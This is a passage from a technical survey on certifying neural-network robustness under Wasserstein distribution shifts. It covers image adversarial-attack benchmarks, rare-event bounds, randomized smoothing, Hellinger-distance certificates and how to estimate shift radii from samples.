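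| Images and network | Unaltered | AutoAttack, order ∞ | Greedy attack, order 2 | Greedy attack, order 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-94-16 | 93.68 | 73.71 | 46.46 | 32.90 |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10 (2023) | 93.69 | 63.89 | 46.04 | 36.27 |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-28-10 (2024) | 73.85 | 39.18 | 10.85 | 6.71 |
| ImageNet, Swin-L | 78.62 | 59.68 | 30.96 | 17.96 |

On the first network, the order-1 attack changed the classification of 60.8% of the images, by mass, from right to wrong. Since the average move over all images was at most 8/255, these images moved by at most about 13/255 on average. AutoAttack can move each image by at most 8/255, and it cannot transfer unused allowance from images it fails to flip to other images.

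Much of the effect comes from the choice of which images to move. A simpler order-1 attack by the same researchers, which moves half the mass of every image by up to twice the radius, reduced the first network's accuracy to 65.25%. At order 2, the attack of Bai and colleagues, which uses gradients to set the moves, reduced that network's accuracy to 58.71%, while the greedy attack reduced it to 46.46%.

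Le and colleagues conclude that existing benchmarks significantly overestimate robustness. This is true if the user expects order-1 shifts. The benchmark figure of 73.71% is for a smaller ball, and the new attack's results are consistent with it.

An attack finds one distribution in the ball, so the accuracy it reaches is an upper bound on the worst-case accuracy. The worst case could be lower, because a better search might find shorter distances to the boundary. The network in the second row of the table did worse than the first against AutoAttack but better against the order-1 attack. It may have fewer images at moderate distances from the boundary, but gradient steps also seem to work less well on it. When Le and colleagues restricted their method to order infinity, it left accuracy 2.5 points above AutoAttack's on this network, compared with 0.3 points on the first. The estimated distances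 may therefore be too long, and the true order-1 accuracy lower than 36.27%.

AutoAttack can also fall short. On the ImageNet network, the method of Le and colleagues reached 58.00% at order infinity, 1.7 points below AutoAttack. The attacks might also overstate the danger for real images, because the published greedy algorithm has no step that keeps pixel values between 0 and 1.

Published certified accuracies can supply the certified distances that a guarantee needs. LipNeXt, a network with Lipschitz constant 1 built by Hu and colleagues, has a certified accuracy of 73.2% on CIFAR-10 at a Euclidean radius of 36/255, or about 0.141. Each certified image must therefore move at least 0.141 before its predicted class changes. An order-1 shift of radius 0.02 can move at most 0.02/0.141, or 14.2%, of the probability mass that far, so accuracy stays at or above 59.0% under any such shift of the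 test images. At a Euclidean radius of 0.5, which Le and colleagues use in other tests, the same calculation gives no guarantee. Their order-1 attack at that radius reduced a different network's accuracy from 95.54% to 55.57%.

### Rare events

Birghila and colleagues proved that a shift has an outsized effect on very rare events under power-law tails, and the same happens with normal tails. Ahn, Chen and Zheng (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Rare-Event Simulation*, study such events for an order-2 ball of radius ρ around a standard normal distribution in n dimensions. The event is a closed convex set whose nearest point lies at distance r from the origin. As r grows, the nominal probability falls at least as fast as the normal tail, roughly like exp(−r²/2), but they prove that the worst-case probability p falls no faster than ρ²/r².

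The proof uses the greedy shift, which moves only inputs within some distance u of the event. The budget ρ² is therefore at most u²p, where p is the worst-case probability, so p is at least ρ²/u². For large r, u is smaller than r, so p is at least ρ²/r². At r = 10 and ρ = 0.001, a half-space has a nominal probability of about 8 × 10⁻²⁴, but its worst-case probability is at least 10⁻⁸.

Their two-dimensional test case is the wedge where x₁ is at least r + 5|x₂|, with ρ = 0.001. The nominal probabilities below come from integrating the normal density over the wedge, and the worst-case ones from Ahn and colleagues' simulations:

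| Distance r | Nominal probability | Worst-case probability | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.35 × 10⁻³ | 2.41 × 10⁻³ | 1.8 |
| 3 | 6.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.40 × 10⁻⁴ | 3.9 |
| 4 | 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.31 × 10⁻⁵ | 20 |
| 5 | 8.5 × 10⁻⁹ | 3.08 × 10⁻⁶ | 360 |

Plain sampling estimates such numbers slowly because few samples land near the event. Ahn and colleagues first rotate the coordinates so that the event's nearest point lies on the first axis. They then draw the first coordinate from an exponential distribution that starts at r − u, where the enlarged event begins, and the other coordinates from the normal distribution. To correct for this change, they weight each sample by the ratio of the original density to the sampling density. They use the same samples to find u and to estimate the probability of the enlarged event.

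They ran each method 100 times with ten million samples per run. At r = 5, the 95% error was 20% of the estimate for plain sampling, 0.07% for an older technique called exponential twisting, and 0.04% for the new method. The new method took 116 seconds, compared with 13 for plain sampling. They prove that the new method's relative error shrinks as the event gets rarer, and report no such proof for exponential twisting. The new method was also the most accurate on a second test, which estimated the chance of a large loss in a portfolio of options on five assets.

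The method requires a convex event, normally distributed nominal inputs and a way to compute the distance from any input to the event. The region where a network's output exceeds a threshold is rarely convex, and its distance from an input is usually unknown. The margin bound still applies to rare events if the constant is certified, but estimating the bound by plain sampling again takes very many nominal inputs.

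## Adding noise to the input or the threshold

An engineer who can change the system can remove the jump in the event's probability by adding fresh Gaussian noise to every input. Let Z be a vector of independent standard normal variables and σ the noise level. On input x the network now computes f(x + σZ), and the event occurs with probability

$$g(x)=\Pr(x+\sigma Z\in A),$$

where A is the set of inputs that trigger it. In the earlier counterexample, all nominal inputs sat at 0.9 − 0.005, and a shift of 0.005 took the alarm's probability from 0 to 1. With σ = 0.1, the same shift takes it from 0.48 to 0.50.

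### A constant that does not depend on the network

For every network and every event, g has Lipschitz constant 1/(σ√(2π)) in the Euclidean norm. To prove this, take two inputs x and y at distance δ. The difference g(x) − g(y) compares the probability of A under two Gaussians, one centred at x and one at y, so its size is at most the total variation distance between them, which is the largest difference over all events. The two Gaussians have the same shape. The one centred at x therefore has the higher density exactly on x's side of the plane midway between the centres. That side has probability Φ(δ/2σ) under the first Gaussian and Φ(−δ/2σ) under the second, where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. It follows that

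$$|g(x)-g(y)|\le\psi(\delta)=\Phi\Big(\frac{\delta}{2\sigma}\Big)-\Phi\Big(-\frac{\delta}{2\sigma}\Big)\le\frac{\delta}{\sigma\sqrt{2\pi}}.$$

The last step holds because ψ(δ) is a normal probability of an interval of width δ/σ, and the normal density never exceeds 1/√(2π).

The bound on expected outputs now applies to g, so over an order-1 ball the event's probability moves by at most ρ/(σ√(2π)), which is about 0.02 for σ = 0.1 and ρ = 0.005. In the running example, noise raises the nominal probability from 0.1 to 0.108, and any shift in the ball leaves it between 0.088 and 0.128. The dual formula gives an exact worst-case rise of 0.0194, so the bound is nearly tight. Without noise, the probability could lie anywhere from almost 0 to 0.2.

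No smaller constant works for all networks, because the probability of an event that occupies a half-space has exactly this slope at the boundary. The same constant holds for any output between 0 and 1, including a class probability from a transformer. Some papers use a larger value. For example, *Improving the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-Off of Classifiers via Adaptive Smoothing* (2023) gives √(2/π)/σ, which is twice the constant above and is the smallest valid constant for outputs between −1 and 1.

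### From single inputs to whole distributions

For larger shifts, ψ itself gives a better bound than its slope at zero. The slope of ψ at δ is proportional to the normal density at δ/2σ, which falls as δ grows, so ψ is concave. For any coupling (X, Y) of P and Q,

$$\big|\mathbb E_Q[g]-\mathbb E_P[g]\big|\le\mathbb E\big[\psi(\|X-Y\|)\big]\le\psi\big(\mathbb E\|X-Y\|\big).$$

The second inequality is Jensen's. Taking the infimum over couplings gives ψ(ρ). Two point masses at distance ρ, with a half-space midway between them as the event, attain this value. For σ = 0.1 the two bounds are:

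| Radius ρ | ρ/(σ√(2π)) | ψ(ρ) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.020 | 0.020 |
| 0.1 | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.79 |
| 0.5 | 1.99 | 0.99 |

Chu's concave certificate also combines a concave curve with Jensen's inequality, but without adding noise. Its curve depends on how the particular loss grows, while ψ depends only on the noise.

The argument predates its use in machine learning. Polyanskiy and Wu (2014), in *Dissipation of information in channels with input constraints*, studied how information is lost as a message passes through a chain of noisy relays. They proved the bound for any one-dimensional noise whose density is symmetric about zero and decreases with distance from it, with ψ(ρ) equal to the probability that the noise is at most ρ/2 in absolute value. They also gave the total variation between two Gaussians in any number of dimensions, which the extension to images needs.

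One application is the central limit theorem. The scaled sum of n coin tosses takes finitely many values, so its total variation distance from a normal distribution is always 1. Adding Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to both makes the distance at most a constant times 1/(σ√n). For tosses worth 1 or −1, with n = 10,000 and σ = 0.1, the probability of any event differs by at most 0.12 between the two noisy distributions. The square-root bound gave a slower rate and applied only to threshold events.

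Adding noise gives every distribution a density, so no density condition is needed. *Robustness of Diffusion Models under Distribution Shift* (2026) applies this to networks that generate data by removing noise. Its original and shifted distributions may lack densities, but adding noise gives both smooth densities.

*Bounding adapted Wasserstein metrics* (2024) allows more general smooth noise. With total variation on the scale used here, its bound is ρ/σ times half the integral of the Euclidean length of the noise density's gradient. In one dimension this gives the Gaussian constant above. In n dimensions the integral grows like √n, so for a 32 × 32 colour image the bound is about 69 times the direct Gaussian bound.

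### Certified accuracy under colour and lighting shifts

Kumar, Goldstein and colleagues (2022) used the argument to prove guarantees on accuracy in *Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts*. Their theorem applies to any performance measure between 0 and 1, such as a score of 1 for a correct label and 0 for a wrong one. Suppose the total variation between the noisy versions of two images at distance δ is at most ψ(δ), for some concave, increasing ψ. Then the noisy model's average performance changes by at most ψ(ρ) under any order-1 shift of radius ρ that leaves the labels unchanged. The theorem does not require Gaussian noise or Euclidean distance.

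This freedom matters for changes such as a colour tint, which barely bothers a person but moves an image a long way in pixel distance. Kumar and colleagues multiply the red, green and blue channels by 2 to the powers θ_R, θ_G and θ_B, then rescale the image so that its brightest value is 1. They define the distance between two images as the length of the shortest vector θ that turns one into the other. Applying θ and then θ′ has the same effect as applying θ + θ′, so noise added to θ behaves like noise in a three-dimensional space.

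Doubling red and halving green, for example, has length √2. With σ = 10, the level used in one comparison, a shift of that average size lowers accuracy by at most 5.6 percentage points. Noise this strong often leaves only one colour channel visible, because a typical draw makes the brightest channel hundreds of times brighter than the next.

They chose the noise to suit each kind of shift:

| Shift | Noise | Bound on the loss of accuracy |
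|---|---|---|
| Colour balance | Gaussian on the three powers | 2Φ(ρ/2σ) − 1 |
| Colour balance | Keep one random channel, blank the others | 0 |
| Brightness and saturation | Uniform from 0 to a on each parameter | ρ/a |
| Hue | Random rotation around the whole colour circle | 0 |
| Any change to pixels | Gaussian on every pixel value | 2Φ(ρ/2σ) − 1 |

The zeros arise because the noise erases the information that the shift alters. If two images differ only by a hue rotation, applying a uniformly random hue rotation to each produces the same distribution of noisy images. On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-110 had 87.9% certified accuracy under hue shifts of any size. Keeping one random channel gave 87.1% under colour shifts of any size.

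These guarantees cover only the shifts that the chosen transformation can produce. If no θ turns one image into another, the distance between them is infinite. So if a new camera changes the colour balance and also blurs the picture, the resulting shift lies outside every ball in the colour distance.

For adversarial attacks, Kumar and colleagues measured the distance between images as Euclidean distance and added noise to the pixels. To simulate an attacker who skips the images that are hardest to change, they attacked an unprotected network and kept only the perturbations shorter than a cutoff. The noisy network's certified accuracy was far higher than the unprotected network's accuracy under attack.

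The theorem also applies to "unlearnable" datasets, in which small changes to each image are meant to make a network trained on the altered images fail on clean ones. If the average change is small, the noisy network's accuracy on clean images must be close to its accuracy on held-out altered images. The experimental results were consistent with this, although the noise substantially lowered accuracy.

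Certification needs only one noisy copy of each image, because the quantity being estimated is a single average over images and noise together. Computing a certificate with 99.9% confidence from 100,000 samples took about 25 seconds. Certifying each prediction separately takes much more computation.

### Tighter bounds at higher orders

The bound ψ(ρ) on the increase in probability is the same for common and rare events, so a bound of 0.02 is useless for an event with nominal probability one in a million. Some weakness of this kind is unavoidable with the Wasserstein distance of order 1. For example, moving 0.1% of the inputs by a distance of 5 stays within a radius of 0.005, and it can raise the event's probability by nearly 0.1 percentage points if the event is almost certain at the new inputs.

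At order infinity the nominal probability helps. Suppose the event has probability p at x under the noise. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the event of probability p that gains most when the Gaussian moves by r is a half-space, and its new probability is Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + r/σ). This expression is concave in p, so Jensen's inequality again carries it to the whole distribution. If the event has average probability p under P with noise, then after an order-infinity shift it has probability at most

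$$\Phi\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p)+\frac{\rho}{\sigma}\Big).$$

For σ = 0.1 and ρ = 0.005, a probability of one in a million can rise to at most 1.3 in a million. In the running example, a probability of 0.108 can rise to at most 0.118 according to the bound, while the true maximum is 0.113.

At order 2, the earlier gradient bound requires smoothness that ReLU networks lack, and adding noise provides it. *Certified Distributional Robustness on Smoothed Classifiers* (Yang, Xiang and colleagues, 2020) proves that averaging a loss between 0 and M over Gaussian noise gives it a gradient with Lipschitz constant 2M/σ². For an event, M is 1, so with σ = 0.1 the constant is 200. The error term in the gradient bound is then 200 × 0.005²/2 = 0.0025. In the running example, the root-mean-square gradient of g is about 1.61, which adds another 0.0081. The event's probability therefore rises by at most 0.011, about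 half the order-1 bound.

Yang and colleagues combined noise with Wasserstein balls before Kumar and colleagues did, but with a different aim. They used duality to derive an upper bound on the worst-case loss and trained networks to make that bound small, approximating the inner maximum by gradient steps. They also proved that the worst case over noisy inputs is no larger than the worst case without noise. This follows from their requirement that the shifted inputs stay within the radius after the noise is added, which leaves fewer shifts to consider.

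For outputs without a limited range, such as a predicted price, the variance under the noise can replace the range. *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression* (2026) gives a certified radius that is equivalent to the following statement. If the output has variance at most C under noise centred at x, then moving x by r changes the average output by at most

$$\sqrt{C\,\big(e^{r^2/\sigma^2}-1\big)}.$$

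When the standard deviation and σ are both 0.1 and r = 0.005, the change is at most about 0.005. At order infinity, one can average this bound over the nominal inputs. That argument fails at order 1 because the expression is convex in r, so Jensen's inequality gives a lower bound on the average where an upper bound is needed.

### Noise on the threshold

Noise can also go on the decision instead of the input. A common way to soften a hard threshold is to replace the indicator by a sigmoid,

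$$s(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(f(x)-t)/\tau}},$$

where the temperature τ sets how gradual the change is. The sigmoid is also the distribution function of the logistic distribution. Therefore s(x) is exactly the probability that f(x) reaches t + τΛ, where Λ is a standard logistic variable. Running the system with a threshold that varies in this way, or triggering the event with probability s(x), gives the same behaviour.

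The steepest slope of 1/(1 + e^(−u)) is 1/4, so s has Lipschitz constant L/(4τ), and the event's probability moves by at most Lρ/(4τ). In the running example with τ = 0.05, the nominal probability is 0.106 and moves by at most 0.025. Polyanskiy and Wu's theorem gives a slightly tighter bound when applied to the output distributions, which are at most Lρ apart. For logistic noise, this bound is tanh(Lρ/(4τ)), which never exceeds 1.

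Adding uniform noise of width w to the threshold makes the event's probability, for a given network output, equal to the ramp from the earlier repair. The ramp is then the exact probability rather than an approximation to the indicator, so the difference between the two no longer loosens the bound.

Unlike noise on the input, noise on the threshold leaves L in the bound. For the margin of the ResNet-56 that Brau and colleagues examined, L is at least 146, so keeping the bound at 0.02 for ρ = 0.005 would require τ to be at least 9.1. The network's margin on their test image was 10.2, so that much noise would make the decision wrong about a quarter of the time even on the unaltered image. A network built to have constant 1 needs much less noise. Threshold noise also requires no sampling, since the formula for s(x) gives the probability from one run of the network.

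A soft threshold is especially useful inside a program. Let the earlier branching program return g₁(x) with probability s(x) and g₀(x) otherwise, with G and D as before. Using the same random number to choose the branch for two inputs makes the choices differ with probability |s(x) − s(y)|. The results therefore satisfy

$$W_1\le\Big(G+\frac{DL}{4\tau}\Big)\rho.$$

This is proportional to ρ, so a chain of soft branches avoids the repeated square roots that hard branches produce.

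The noise makes decisions near the threshold random. If the car with the 10-metre braking rule uses τ = 0.5 metres, it brakes with probability 12% at an estimate of 11 metres and fails to brake with the same probability at 9 metres. Mixing the two actions in proportion s(x) would remove the randomness, but the car would brake at half strength when the estimate is exactly 10 metres, which may be worse than braking fully or not at all.

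### The price of noise

All of these guarantees apply to the system with noise. *Position* (2025), a paper on the limits of certified robustness, notes that randomized smoothing certifies a smoothed classifier built from the original model. If engineers certify the noisy version but deploy the original, a small shift can still take an event from probability 0 to 1. The noise must also be independent of the input. The guarantees still hold if an attacker knows every weight of the network, but not if the attacker knows the next noise draw and can subtract it.

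Noise changes the nominal behaviour, sometimes badly. In the running example, the alarm rate rose by less than a percentage point, but the disturbance is much larger in high dimensions. Gaussian noise with σ = 0.1 on the 3,072 values of a CIFAR image has a Euclidean length of about 5.5, over a thousand times the radius of 0.005. Kumar and colleagues therefore used networks that other researchers had trained on noisy images. Doubling σ halves the bound for small shifts but makes the images harder to classify.

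A denoising network placed between the noise and the classifier can recover some accuracy without weakening the guarantee, because the denoiser and classifier together are still a function of the noisy input. According to *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025), the denoiser's errors create a shift of their own at larger radii. In one comparison, training the classifier on the hardest of these errors raised certified accuracy at radius 1.25 from 89.8% to 92.0%.

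If the radius measures the largest change to any pixel value, the constant 1/(σ√(2π)) also gains the usual conversion factor of √n.

For individual decisions, the usual remedy for random answers is a vote. Randomized smoothing runs the network on many noisy copies of an input and returns the most frequent class. If the winner has probability at least p₁ under the noise and every other class at most p₂, the vote cannot change within a Euclidean distance of

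$$\frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_1)-\Phi^{-1}(p_2)\big).$$

With σ = 0.5, p₁ = 0.8 and p₂ = 0.2, the certified distance is 0.42. But taking a vote reintroduces a hard threshold, so the error rate under an order-1 shift can jump when many inputs have nearly tied votes. Bounding it therefore requires using the certified distances in the same greedy calculation as for other classifiers.

Voting takes a lot of computation because p₁ and p₂ have to be estimated. Brau and colleagues name this as one drawback compared with networks that have a known Lipschitz constant. The other is that the guarantees hold only with some probability, and higher confidence requires more computation. However, smoothing can certify more images. On ImageNet, at a radius of 0.14, it reaches a certified accuracy of 56.1%, against 41.2% at almost the same radius for LipNeXt, a network with Lipschitz constant 1.

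*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026), which reports the 56.1%, reduces this drawback by weakening the guarantee. It replaces the certificate with a fast test on one noisy copy of the image and uses unlabelled calibration images to tune how strict the test is. The method guarantees that, on average, at most 5% of future inputs pass the test even though a perturbation has changed their predicted class. One of the calibration methods allows for the perturbation by requiring a lower rate on the unperturbed images, computed from the formula with Φ⁻¹. At radius 0.14 and σ = 0.5, a rate of 2.7% on unperturbed images guarantees a rate of at most 5% after the attack.

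Their results for a ResNet on ImageNet were:

| Method | Images certified | Network runs per image | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomized smoothing | 70.1% | 2,000 | For each image |
| Cheap test alone | 56.1% | 51 | On average |
| Cheap test, then smoothing if it rejects | 72.4% | 829 | On average |

In every row, 50 of the runs are used to choose the class by vote. The observed error rate was 2.29%, within the permitted 5%. The guarantee covers order-infinity shifts but not order-1 shifts, because the attack may move each image by at most the radius.

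### Black-box bounds under another distance

A different measure of shift gives bounds for any network without adding noise. Weber, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Certifying Out-of-Domain Generalization for Blackbox Functions*, use the Hellinger distance H, which compares the densities p and q of the two distributions:

$$H^2=\frac12\int\big(\sqrt p-\sqrt q\big)^2.$$

It equals 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that share no inputs. The functions √p and √q behave like vectors of length 1, and the cosine of the angle between them is 1 − H². Weber and colleagues derive a bound on any bounded loss from the inner products of such vectors. For an event with nominal probability p_A and shifted probability q_A, their bound simplifies to a statement about angles:

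$$\arcsin\sqrt{q_A}\le\arcsin\sqrt{p_A}+\arccos(1-H^2),$$

as long as the right side is at most a right angle. For a nominal error rate of 10% and H = 0.1, the error rate after the shift is at most 20%. A shift that only changes the relative weights of correctly and incorrectly classified inputs attains this value.

The bound can be computed from samples of the losses under P alone, so Weber and colleagues could apply it to EfficientNet-B7 on ImageNet and to the language model BERT on Yelp reviews. They also tested it on two classes of handwritten digits, where the link between colour and class was reversed after training. Their classifier relied on colour, so it made no errors on the original digits and failed on the recoloured ones. If 10% of the digits have the new colouring, H is about 0.23 and the bound on the error rate is exactly 10%, before any allowance for sampling error.

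Hellinger and Wasserstein distances suit different shifts. Changing the shares of two classes from 50:50 to 51:49 gives H = 0.007 no matter how far apart the classes are, while W₁ grows with the distance between them. Moving a point mass by 0.005 gives W₁ = 0.005 but H = 1, so the Hellinger bound is trivial. The bound is also loose in the running example, where raising every input by 0.005 gives H = 0.07 and an upper bound of 0.168 on an event whose true probability becomes 0.105.

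Weber and colleagues compared their Hellinger bound with two Wasserstein certificates on artificial data from a mixture of Gaussians. They shifted the data by a fixed vector, whose length determines both distances. They used small networks with smooth activation functions, because the Wasserstein methods required them, and varied the number and width of the layers. One Wasserstein certificate used the network's Lipschitz constant, and the other used the dual formula with a bound on how fast the gradient changes. Both became looser as the networks grew, and the dual certificate soon became uninformative for larger shifts. The Hellinger bound hardly depended on the architecture.

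The comparison favours the Hellinger bound in one respect, because Gaussian clusters overlap with their shifted copies, which keeps H well below 1 for small shifts. A Wasserstein ball of the same radius also contains distributions that share no inputs with the original, and the Wasserstein certificates must hold for those too.

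## Where the radius and the nominal value come from

Every bound so far requires the expected output or event probability under the nominal distribution P, as well as the radius ρ. Neither can be determined from the network's weights alone. The nominal value is fairly easy to estimate from test data. The radius concerns inputs that the network may not have received yet, so it usually rests on weaker evidence.

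### The nominal value

Suppose the outputs lie between 0 and 1, and we average them over N independent inputs from P. By an inequality that Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963, this sample mean lies within

$$\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta)}{2N}}$$

of the expected output with probability at least 1 − δ. For 10,000 inputs and 99% confidence, the sampling error is at most 0.016. An indicator also lies between 0 and 1, so the same limit holds for an alarm rate. The effect of the shift comes on top. With L = 1 and ρ = 0.005, the sample mean lies within 0.021 of the expected output under every Q in the ball. Reducing the sampling error to 0.005 as well would take about 106,000 inputs.

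The inequality requires independent inputs and a network fixed in advance. Taking 100 images from each of 100 patients gives 10,000 images but only 100 independent samples, so the limit becomes 0.16. If engineers try 1,000 networks on the same 10,000 independent inputs and keep the best, all 1,000 sample means must be accurate at once, which raises the limit to 0.025. Kuhn and colleagues call this problem the optimizer's curse in their 2019 tutorial. On average, the lowest sample loss among the candidates underestimates their lowest true loss.

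Hoeffding's inequality gives loose bounds for rare events. If an alarm has probability p, the probability of seeing no alarms on N independent inputs is (1 − p)^N. After 10,000 inputs without an alarm, we can therefore say with 99% confidence that p is below 0.00046, while the one-sided form of Hoeffding's inequality gives an upper bound of 0.015.

A calculation can replace sampling when P is given by a formula and the input has few dimensions. In the running example, we can cut the interval from 0 to 1 into 100 equal cells and bound the output on each. The lower bounds average 0.495 and the upper bounds average 0.505, so the expected output must lie between these two values. With ten inputs, the same grid would have 10²⁰ cells. The result also applies only to the distribution the formula describes, so if real inputs don't follow it exactly, the radius has to cover the difference.

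If engineers take P to be the test set, with equal weight on each input, the nominal value has no sampling error, but the radius must cover the distance from the test set to the population as well as any later shift. In one dimension, this distance is small. For example, 10,000 uniform draws between 0 and 1 lie, on average, 0.003 from the uniform distribution in W₁. In high dimensions, the distance is so large that it is far better to take P to be the population and use Hoeffding's inequality to bound the sampling error in the nominal value.

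### Radii from assumptions and from models

A designer can simply assume a radius and calculate how far the outputs could move under a shift of that size. It is often more informative to choose the largest acceptable change and solve for the radius. If the mean output may drift by at most 0.02 and L is 1, any shift up to a radius of 0.02 is acceptable. If the probability of an event may change by at most 0.05 and the output density is at most 1, the square-root bound gives a radius of only 0.00125. Whoever knows the inputs best can then judge whether shifts of that size are likely.

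The radius can also be too large for the bound to be informative. *Universal generalization guarantees for Wasserstein distributionally robust models* (Le and Malick, 2024) defines a critical radius from the average transport cost between each nominal input and the nearest point where the loss is largest. For the mean output of the running example, this radius is 0.5, where the worst case reached its ceiling of 1.

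Physical knowledge of the shift gives firmer numbers. If a known transformation T turns each nominal input x into T(x), pairing the two is a coupling, so the average distance between x and T(x) is a valid radius at order 1. Suppose a new camera raises each of the 3,072 values in a 32 × 32 colour image by one step on the 255-step scale, or 1/255. The Euclidean radius is then √3072/255, or about 0.217. If only 5% of the images come from this camera, the order-1 radius is about 0.011. When several effects occur in sequence, the triangle inequality lets us add their radii, provided each radius holds for images already changed by the earlier effects.

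Such a model is only as complete as its list of effects, a limit it shares with the colour distance of Kumar and colleagues.

### Estimating a radius from samples

Given samples from both P and Q, a natural estimate of ρ is the Wasserstein distance between the samples. But this distance is positive even when P and Q are identical, because the samples still differ. By the triangle inequality, the true distance is at most the distance between the samples plus the distance from each sample to its own population.

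Fournier and Guillin (2013), in *On the rate of convergence in Wasserstein distance of the empirical measure*, bound that last distance. At order 1, for N independent samples in n dimensions, its average is at most a constant times

- N^(−1/2) for n = 1,
- N^(−1/2) log(1 + N) for n = 2,
- N^(−1/n) for n of 3 or more.

The constant depends on the dimension and on how spread out P is. Ignoring it, the last rate gives these values:

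| Dimension n | N = 1,000 | N = 1 million | N = 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| 100 | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.81 |
| 3,072 | 0.998 | 0.996 | 0.993 |

With N samples in n dimensions, the radius shrinks in proportion to N^(−1/n), so halving it takes 2ⁿ times as many samples, as Kuhn and colleagues note in their survey. For a small colour image, 2ⁿ has 925 digits. Chu calculates N^(−1/n) at the scale of the language model GPT-3, with 12,288 dimensions and a billion samples, and gets 0.998, compared with 1 for a single sample.

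The reason is that samples in many dimensions leave most of the space empty. Fournier and Guillin divide a cube into about N small cubes, each with side N^(−1/n) up to a constant factor. With a probability that does not vanish as N grows, about half of the small cubes contain no sample. Much of the mass in an empty small cube has to travel at least a fixed fraction of that cube's side to reach a sample.

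The ignored constant makes matters worse for uniformly random 32 × 32 colour images. A ball of Euclidean radius 13 fills less than 10⁻⁴³ of the cube of all such images, so balls around a billion samples cover almost none of it. Nearly all the mass lies more than 13 from every sample, so W₁ between the empirical and uniform distributions is at least 13. This holds for any billion images, however they are chosen. By comparison, a point mass on one plain grey image is about 16 from the uniform distribution.

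Real photographs are far from random pixels, which is the main reason to hope for a faster rate than their pixel count suggests. *Sharp asymptotic and finite-sample rates of convergence of empirical measures* (Weed and Bach, 2017) proves that the rate depends on an intrinsic dimension, defined by how many small balls are needed to cover almost all of the probability mass. If pictures of one object vary smoothly, and only with brightness and two viewing angles, the rate is N^(−1/3) however many pixels they have. The rate can also change with N. For a distribution made of a few tight clusters, the Wasserstein distance between the sample and the true distribution at first shrinks as it would for a few points, and the slow rate appears only when that distance is about as small as the clusters.

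However, a low intrinsic dimension is hard to prove from data, and a certified radius would also require knowing the constants. Kuhn and colleagues cite explicit constants that Fournier published in 2023.

Rare, distant inputs cause a separate difficulty, even in one dimension. In an example from Fournier and Guillin, P has finite moments only below some order q, and the distance shrinks no faster than N^(−(q−1)/q) because a sample may well contain none of the distant inputs that account for much of the transport cost. For q = 1.25 this rate is N^(−1/5), or about 0.06 for a million samples, again ignoring the constant factor.

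### Why a radius of order 1/√N can be enough

The slow rate describes the largest sampling error over all functions with Lipschitz constant 1, and the error for a given network is usually much smaller. For the random images, one function with a large error is the distance from x to the nearest sample. It has Lipschitz constant 1 and equals 0 at every sample, but its average under P is at least 13. This function depends on the sample. For a network fixed before sampling, with outputs between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality bounds the sampling error at a rate of 1/√N in any dimension.

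The problem is harder when the network was trained on the same data. Researchers want the worst-case loss over a small ball around the training sample to exceed the true expected loss for every network in a family at once. The older proof chose a ball large enough to contain P, which requires a radius of order N^(−1/n). In *Finite-Sample Guarantees for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Gao (2020) gave what he described as the first finite-sample guarantee for general losses that avoids this dependence on dimension. His bound includes extra error terms, which researchers later tried to remove.

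Azizian, Iutzeler and Malick (2023), in *Exact Generalization Guarantees for (Regularized) Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Models*, removed them for order-2 balls. They prove that a radius of order 1/√N is enough if the inputs lie in a bounded convex set and the losses are twice differentiable with uniformly bounded derivatives. The mean squared gradient under P must also stay above a single positive number for every loss in the family, and the radius must not be too large.

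A variant of the running example shows why the gradient matters. Let P put half its mass at −1, where the output is 0, and half at 2, where the output is 1. The gradient is zero at both points. With 10,000 samples, the sample mean of the output typically misses the true mean of 0.5 by about 0.004, because the samples rarely split evenly between the two points. Shifts within an order-2 ball of radius 1/√N = 0.01 can raise the mean output by only 0.000025, by moving a tiny share of the mass from −1 to 1, so the ball is far too small to cover the sampling error.

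Le and Malick drop the gradient and smoothness conditions, so their theorem covers ReLU networks. They require a bounded input space, a family of continuous losses that is not too rich, and a positive critical radius. However, their ρ limits the average transport cost, which for the order-2 Wasserstein distance is the distance squared, so a cost of order 1/√N corresponds to a distance of order N^(−1/4). In the two-point example, a squared-distance budget of 0.01 allows the mean to rise by 0.0025, which is of the same order as the sampling error.

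The constants in Le and Malick's theorem are large. They depend on the largest loss, on a measure of the family's richness called Dudley's entropy, and on λ_low, a lower limit on the multiplier λ in the dual formula. If all three equal 1 and the critical radius is 0.5, the theorem requires more than ten million samples at 99% confidence, and the radius at that sample size is still 0.09. For networks, the entropy grows like the square root of the number of parameters. An entropy of 1,000 would raise the requirement to about two trillion samples. Le and Malick acknowledge that the constants could be improved and estimate λ_low only for linear and logistic regression.

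An experiment by Chu also suggests that actual networks are less sensitive to dimension than the hardest function. Chu trained networks to resist attacks on 1,000 handwritten digits with 196, 784 or 3,136 pixels. Over ten runs, the gap between training and test accuracy was larger at 196 pixels than at 3,136, whereas N^(−1/n) grows with n. But the pixel counts suggest that these are the same digits at different resolutions, in which case their intrinsic dimension may hardly differ.

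None of these results supplies a radius for a real change of population. A sample from P, however large, contains no information about which Q will come next. Azizian and colleagues make the division explicit. If sampling alone requires a radius of ρ_N and the user chooses a larger ρ, the guarantee also covers every Q whose order-2 distance from P is at most

$$\sqrt{\rho\,(\rho-\rho_N)}.$$

If ρ_N = 0.01, a radius of ρ = 0.05 leaves 0.04 for a real shift. A radius of ρ = 0.01 leaves nothing, and the size of the real shift has to come from another source.

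### Outliers and the choice of ground distance

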